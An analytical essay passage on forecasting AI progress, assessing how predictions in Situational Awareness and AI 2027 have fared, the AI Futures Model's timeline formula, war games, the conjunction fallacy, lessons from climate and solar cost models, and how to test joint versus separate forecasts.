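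Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their four classes of scenario because they thought the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. Their evidence ended in October 2025. Since then, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has reached about a working week. At the current pace, two more doublings would bring it to about a month, the "progress continues" level, by the middle of 2027. The measure covers mainly software tasks, and other abilities may take much longer. But anyone using the four classes now should assume a higher starting level than Hobbs and colleagues did.

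### "Situational Awareness" after two and a half years

A narrative follows one possible future in detail, while a matrix compares several. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that linked technology, capital and geopolitics. He expected more compute and better algorithms to produce AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also expected companies to spend trillions of dollars to get there, and rivalry with China to push the American government to take charge of the effort.

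In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of his predictions. Its author disclosed that an AI model had done much of the research and drafting, so the verdicts deserve some caution. The table leaves out two that were too early to grade.

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models surpass college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | AI can do some week-long software tasks |
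| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track | AI research has sped up, at least at Anthropic |
| Investment rises towards trillions of dollars | Ahead of schedule | About $1 trillion in 2026, though higher memory prices account for much of the growth |
| Open-source models fade, and secret methods give America a lasting lead | Wrong | Chinese models remain about six months behind |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | More plausible since METR's study |
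| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | The deadline hasn't passed |

When the scorecard appeared, revenue was behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since passed that figure, at roughly $118 billion, but neither company has reached it alone.

The wrong prediction matters most for the politics. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their methods and their models' weights, or parameters, like state secrets, to turn a lead in compute into a lasting national advantage. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy only delays rivals. A commenter replied that open models were still far enough behind that the case for an arms race held. The author defended the verdict but agreed to reopen it if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models, a kind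 of threshold the matrix lacks.

This assessment could still change, because American companies and officials have since restricted distillation and chip rentals. If the gap widens, Aschenbrenner will have correctly predicted the advantage but expected it too soon.

### How the authors graded "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a more detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year, while China tries to catch up. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leaders slow down.

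AI 2027 is named after the year its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later. A milestone might have a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 15 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Its most likely year would be 2027, but its median would be 2029. Readers who took 2027 as a firm prediction were more confident than the authors.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the real pace of change in 2025 with the scenario's on each measurable quantity, and arrived at their grade of about 65 percent. The quantities covered coding benchmarks, task lengths, revenue and company valuations, AI's effect on research speed, and compute.

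The grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the fifteen predictions. Seven were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The plain average is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. They preferred to average by category because they thought capability was a better guide than compute. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the grade by ten points or more.

Two of the grades are also debatable. Task lengths grew 1.04 times as fast as in the authors' underlying model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. AI's effect on research speed scored badly partly because they had overestimated its starting level. In comments published with the AI Futures Project's review, one author told a reader that this made the grade "arguably" too harsh.

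In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent, after dropping some old predictions. The largest error was now in the prediction of how much the public cared about AI, though the project doubted that it had chosen a good survey to measure this. The table compares some of the scenario's claims with events.

| Claim | Date in the scenario | What happened |
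|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| The leading company earns $55 billion a year | End of 2026 | Anthropic reached a rate of about $68 billion in the third quarter |
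| AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take about three working weeks | End of 2026 | About one working week in November |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Mid-2026 | Uncertain, but possibly half that |
| China merges its AI projects and gives compute top priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Not achieved |

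Increasing task length from one working week to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or nearly six months at the current rate. The scenario was therefore about half a year too fast on task length, or more if METR's figure refers to a 50 percent success rate. It was too slow on revenue and, if METR is right, on AI's contribution to research.

### Did the geopolitical claims fare worse?

The claims about China's position were fairly accurate, but those about government actions were poor. The six-month lag was nearly right because it extended an existing trend. The AI Futures Project also considers 12 percent a reasonable figure for China's share of compute. But if the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, as 80,000 Hours reports, China's share can't exceed one seventeenth, or about 6 percent. The figures may differ because the two sources count rented chips differently.

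The predicted merger of China's AI projects depended on a decision in Beijing and hasn't happened. Beijing turned away most H200s to help its own chipmakers, which is hard to reconcile with putting compute first. The claim that failed in *Situational Awareness* was its most important one geopolitically, and its clearest prediction about state action is still unresolved.

This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, but it has a plausible explanation. A revenue forecast averages over millions of customers, while a handful of officials can make or drop a policy in a week. Policy forecasts are also harder to grade. A company that earns two thirds of the predicted revenue is partly on track, but there is no useful way to give partial credit for a prediction that a government will merge its laboratories by a given date. Nobody can tell yet whether Beijing will act in 2027, which would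 mean the scenario was early, or never act, which would mean it was wrong.

The graders know more about technology too. *AI 2027* says that its authors aren't experts on China, and they left the budget of the largest Chinese AI company ungraded for lack of data.

### The model behind the dates

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, and the AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray thought it underestimated the inertia of the real world, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian account of a *Guardian* article. By then the group had moved its forecast for automated coding to around the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

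These dates come from the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up the research that improves it. A simplified version has three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding now (u), how much it would do so once coding is automated (U), and how many months the speed-up minus one takes to double (D). The wait in months is

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and D at 5 months, which gives a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. The wait falls to 13 months if u is 4, the average estimate by Anthropic's staff, and rises to 44 months if u is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower limit. Disagreement about the current value of u can therefore move the date by two and a half years.

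The group also estimated the date from task lengths and from revenue, and the three methods roughly agreed. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs and acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced those choices. All three methods also use the same projections of compute.

In November, METR's study implied that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, an acceleration that large by that month had less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering makes sense if the model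 is sound, but when so few of its futures match what happened, the model may be wrong. The group hadn't yet found out why it missed.

The model also combines fewer subjects than the narrative does. Its compute projections come from outside the model, so higher revenue doesn't lead to more chips. As of August, those projections dated from the previous December. Its forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Readers who want to know how investors or governments might respond need the narrative or a war game.

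### How an AI war game works

The organisers of a war game write an opening situation and assign roles, such as the American president, the Chinese leadership or the head of an AI company. One participant may play the AI systems. Each turn covers months or years. The players negotiate, often in secret, and then choose actions such as buying more compute, releasing or withholding a model, imposing controls, sabotaging a rival or agreeing to a pause. An umpire uses a model, dice or judgement to work out the results, then describes the new situation. In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running AI games, teams playing states and companies choose both research projects and policies.

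Kokotajlo and colleagues list war games among the sources for *AI 2027*, along with trends and expert feedback. Games can reveal moves that an author working alone would overlook. If someone had played the Chinese government in a war game before the Institute for Progress modelled H200 sales, that player might have refused the chips in the first turn, and the analysts would have known to estimate the chance of a refusal.

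A few games can't supply that estimate. If Beijing refused in seven games out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 35 to 93 percent. Even many games would measure only how these players behave under these rules. Most players have never governed a country, and they lose nothing if they start a war. If the umpire assumes that AI improves very fast, every game may end in a crisis, and playing fifty games won't show whether the assumption is right.

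A single game can still show that something is possible. If two experienced officials both mistake a rival's precaution for an attack, their governments have good reason to check whether they could make the same mistake.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

The main objection to scenarios is that detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high on average. This can't be right, since every case of an invasion and a break is also a case of a break:

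P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A story with twenty steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before, has a 12 percent chance of coming true in full. *AI 2027* has many more steps and presents its story as one of many possible futures.

But multiplying the probabilities of all those steps to conclude that superhuman AI is almost impossible would repeat the multiple stage fallacy, because AI could automate research even if China never merged its laboratories. Readers can avoid both errors by separating the few claims a plan depends on from the details that make the story vivid, and giving each claim its own probability.

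Detail can also help forecasters correct an estimate that was too low. Those who considered only a diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland. Once they had, they would have needed to raise their estimate of a break to at least that of an invasion followed by a break to be consistent.

People who use scenarios reply that a story can be useful for testing a plan even if it is unlikely. Suppose better security at AI companies would cost $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if a rival tried to steal a leading model. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of such an attempt is more than 5 percent, whatever else happens in the story.

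A scenario can also expose links that separate forecasts miss. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's security affects how far behind China is, because stealing a model can close the gap almost immediately. Real companies haven't reached the security level that the scenario gave OpenBrain by mid-2026. A forecaster who extends the six-month lag to 2027 therefore needs to estimate the probability of theft, which can't be derived from benchmark trends or counts of Chinese chips.

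## Whether joined forecasts are more accurate

A scenario may alert forecasters to the link between model theft and China's lag, but adding that link won't necessarily improve their forecast, because they could badly misjudge its strength. The cases so far, from memory prices to rented chips, leave little doubt that technology, money and politics affect one another, but there is much less evidence that modelling these effects makes forecasts more accurate.

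### The cost of estimating a link

A forecaster who includes a real link between technology, capital and geopolitics but misjudges its strength may make a larger error than one who leaves the link out.

Suppose ten influences from finance and politics affect how fast compute will grow next year. Bank lending typically moves growth by 6 percentage points in one direction or the other, and the remaining nine influences move it by 1 point each. Events that nobody can foresee add a typical error of 5 points. To keep the example simple, assume that the influences are independent and that the forecaster knows how each will turn out, but has to estimate from past data how strongly it affects growth. Independent errors combine through their squares:

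total error = √(5² + the square of each omitted effect + the square of each estimation error)

| Links included | Total error if each estimate is off by 2 points | Total error if each estimate is off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| All ten | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Lending only | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Including all ten links barely improves the forecast in the first case and makes it considerably worse in the second, even though every link is real. A link improves the forecast only if its effect is larger than the error in estimating it.

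Forecasters can't always tell which link is the strong one. If their estimates are off by 3 points, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the nine weak links will appear to have an effect of 6 points or more. They also have to predict lending. If they can predict only a quarter of its variance, and their estimate of its effect is off by 2 points, including lending reduces the total error only to 7.9 points instead of 6.2.

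In principle, a link need not make a forecast worse on average, because the forecaster can discount an uncertain estimate of the link's strength. But for a weak link with an estimation error of 3 points, the best discount keeps only a tenth of the estimate, so the link hardly changes the forecast. The forecaster would also need to know the link's true strength to find that discount.

### Simple and complex methods

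*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collects 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers, on subjects such as sales, air travel and elections. The simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 84 percent of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average. In a test on air passenger numbers, for example, a method that only smooths and extends past figures had errors about 11 percent smaller than the average error of ten econometric models, which used more information.

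These totals are rough. Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude, and 62 of the comparisons concern extrapolation methods. They also define a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has, and they count splitting a problem into parts as a simplification. A short table of conditional probabilities for chips, money and policy could therefore count as simple, while a neural network that extends a single benchmark would count as complex. Most of the review doesn't test whether forecasters should combine different subjects.

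Some of the closest evidence on joined forecasts concerns simultaneous equations, in which each equation includes a variable that another one predicts. By 1985, Armstrong had found five studies that compared simultaneous equations with simpler methods, and the equations didn't improve accuracy in any of them.

Information from more sources can still help if the forecaster combines it simply. Nine statistical models of American presidential elections used a total of 27 different variables. Andreas Graefe put all 27 on a common scale and gave them equal weight, which produced an error 48 percent lower than the typical model's and 29 percent lower than the best model's. Equal weights avoid most estimation error because the forecaster doesn't estimate how strongly each variable affects the result. The forecaster still has to know whether each variable raises or lowers the result, and in AI that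 isn't always clear. Better algorithms, for instance, could raise or lower spending on chips.

Acting out an interaction may also work better than reasoning about it. Kesten Green had people play the parties in eight conflicts and used their usual decision as the forecast. These forecasts had 47 percent less error than those of experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In a later study, people who only thought about each party's role did little better than guessing. These results support using war games to forecast strategic responses, though advocates of the method ran the experiments. Each conflict in the later study also had only about three or four possible decisions, since guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. A government reacting to a new AI system has many more options.

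### The dispute over climate models

GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type of model with which climate researchers have more experience than AI forecasters. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called the climate versions "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, with huge effects on the results. One such input is the discount rate, which converts future damage into today's money. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $226 billion today at a rate of 1.5 percent and $20 billion at 4 percent, so the choice of rate alone can change the result elevenfold.

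Pindyck also objected that the equations for the damage from warming had no basis in theory or data, and that the models were no help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. He thought they gave a false impression of precision. In a later article, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes, he recommended a simpler and more transparent approach. Part of his criticism also applies to the parameter ranges in RAND's model of two blocs.

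Defenders of integrated models can reply that governments somehow have to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage. A simpler method would still need a discount rate, and in a published model critics can at least find the assumptions and change them. This dispute is mostly about how to value damage far in the future, so nobody can settle it by comparing forecasts with results.

### Solar power as a test

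The cost of solar power is a better test. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared the actual cost of solar installations between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections by nine teams that run integrated models. Costs fell by 15 percent a year, while the average projected decline was 2.6 percent and every projection was below 6 percent. After ten years, the average projection would put costs at nearly four times their actual level, and even a 6 percent annual decline would put them at 2.7 times that level. Modellers call these results "projections" to signal that they don't intend them as forecasts, but the models inform climate policy around the world.

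A forecast published in 2010 did far better with a single equation, known as Wright's law or the experience curve:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative production, the total made so far, cuts the cost by the same percentage. Suppose the cut is 20 percent. If cumulative production grows by 44 percent a year, the long-run growth rate of solar energy, costs fall by 69 percent in ten years. At only 15 percent a year, costs fall by 36 percent over the same period.

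The growth in solar panel production came from a feedback loop between politics, capital and technology. Governments, notably Germany's, guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market for panels. Chinese manufacturers borrowed heavily, often from state banks, to build factories that supplied it. Higher production made panels cheaper, which made it easier for other governments to support solar power. A specialist in any one of these subjects would have seen only part of the loop.

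The integrated models did link cost to production, many of them through Wright's law. But many also assume a planner with perfect foresight, who sees that solar power will become cheap and builds an implausible amount of it at once, as GATE's planner does with AI. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar power could spread and set a floor on its cost, though nobody knew what the right limits were. Real costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and every limit made the projections more pessimistic. The models included a real feedback loop between cost and production, but the limits weakened it so much that a forecaster who ignored most of the loop made more accurate forecasts.

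The experience curve, however, needs production figures to predict costs. In their tests, Way and colleagues used the actual production figures for the years they were forecasting. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict those figures too, and they depended on German subsidies and Chinese factories.

In tests on past data, Wright's law, which links costs to production, was about as accurate as a version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The link didn't noticeably improve accuracy, probably because production had grown so steadily that time was a good substitute for it. It would matter if a government suddenly ended its subsidies. Researchers have also proposed adding patents and research spending to the equation, but Way and colleagues left them out because nobody had tested such models properly and extra parameters can fit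 noise in the data.

Technology does not always improve faster than complicated models predict. The costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and the integrated models were better at forecasting established ones such as fossil fuels. Simple judgements can also be too optimistic. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

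Forecasters have also kept missing sudden falls in solar prices. pv magazine reports that none of the 40 studies in one comparison predicted the plunge that followed a collapse in the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels. AI forecasters could make a similar mistake when the memory shortage ends.

### How forecasters of AI have scored

In the same 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7 percent chance and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent.

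Across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it only weakly outperformed the no-change algorithm and didn't beat the trend algorithm. Anyone who claims that a joint forecast is better therefore has to show that it beats both trend extrapolation and other experts' forecasts.

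In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 participants forecast AI capability, revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. Most of the median benchmark forecasts were close.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
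| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The error on revenue was by far the most important. Part of it came from the outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion that the organisers had supplied. But revenue grew almost fivefold, so extending the trend by tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion.

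A good technology forecast clearly didn't give participants a good revenue forecast. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and their revenue forecast much too low, so they had underestimated the revenue a given level of capability would bring by even more than they had underestimated revenue itself. Still, the results don't show that a joined model would have done better, because each question was scored separately and nobody had to forecast revenue for a given benchmark score. The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, with a January deadline, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

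The annual State of AI Report makes predictions about research, business and politics together. It graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't judge this 48 percent hit rate without a probability for each prediction, because it could be excellent if the predictions were bold or poor if they were safe. The report also grades each prediction separately, so a forecaster gets no extra credit for correctly expecting two events to occur together.

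### Forecasts of combinations

The largest set of scored joint forecasts seems to come from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested AI systems as forecasters, though most of those forecasts are unrelated to AI development. *ForecastBench* gave 17 language models 1,000 questions, half of which paired two events. For each pair, a model had to estimate the probability of each possible outcome: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

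They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On single events, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the best language model 0.122. With the combinations included, the figures were 0.076 and 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled. (Scores on combinations tend to be lower because someone who knows nothing can give each of the four a 25 percent chance and score 0.19.)

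Superforecasters' time was expensive, so Karger and colleagues didn't ask them the paired questions and instead multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were independent. These products beat the models' joint forecasts, but the superforecasters were also better at single questions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether joining helped or hurt. Each model also forecast the two events separately, so comparing its joint forecasts with the product of its own separate ones would be a much cleaner test.

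Those models are now old, and AI forecasters have improved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by Metaculus, reports that its professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four results could have been chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that by July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31 against 36 for top professionals, and expected them to match the professionals about six months later. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave Brier scores on prediction-market questions, where lower is better, of 0.059 for the best system and 0.039 for superforecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that gap. None of these figures measures how well people or AI systems judge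 combinations.

No published study appears to have compared joint and separate forecasts of AI development on the same questions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have collected conditional forecasts, but most of them won't resolve before 2029. Metaculus's Conditional Cup finished in 2024, but all its participants answered conditional pairs, so there was no group making separate forecasts to compare them with.

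### How a controlled comparison would work

The organisers would choose sets of related questions for the coming year, such as whether the best score on a benchmark passes a threshold, whether capex exceeds a certain amount, and whether Washington tightens a particular rule. They would then assign forecasters at random to three groups and add a baseline:

- separate: specialists answer only the questions on their own subject, and the organisers multiply the probabilities
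- conditional: specialists also say how their answer would change with each result in the other subjects, and the organisers combine the answers
- joint: each forecaster studies all the subjects and gives a probability for every combination
- trend baseline: a program extends each series and assumes that past correlations continue

Every group should have the same number of forecasters on each question, because medians of larger groups tend to be more accurate. Everyone should also have the same amount of time and the same deadline. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which concerns American politics, is a good model for registering forecasts because it dates them and keeps resolved questions visible. But one AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July and could use almost six more weeks of news.

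Registering forecasts in advance matters especially for AI forecasters, because a search for past news can turn up the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. The paper also acknowledges leaks in 1.65 percent of search results, and the system's live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

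The organisers also have to score the combinations. In the earlier example, progress, lending and open trade each have a 50 percent chance, but all depend on relations between the United States and China. Both the separate and the joint group would answer 50 percent to each question, so scoring one question at a time would show no difference between them. The organisers can instead add up the squared errors for all eight combinations, so that a lower score is better. The separate group gives each combination 12.5 percent and scores 0.875 whatever happens. A joint group with the correct probabilities scores 0.55 if all three conditions hold or all three fail, and 1.19 if the result is mixed. The joint group averages 0.72, but the separate group scores better in the 27 percent of cases where the result is mixed.

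The organisers would need about 27 independent sets of questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large. They would need about 7,000 sets if the shared cause were weaker, so that each condition had a 60 percent chance under good relations and a 40 percent chance under bad relations. But the chance that all three conditions hold would then be 14 percent, compared with 12.5 percent if they were independent, and few plans depend on so small a difference.

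Even 27 independent sets may be hard to find. The organisers could ask about different companies, countries and quarters, but many of the results would depend on the same interest rates and the same US-China relations. They would probably need to ask questions over several years.

Using AI forecasters could make the experiment cheap. The best entrants in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question, so 20 AI teams could each answer 1,000 questions for a total of about $28,000. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a method that helps AI forecasters might not help human specialists.
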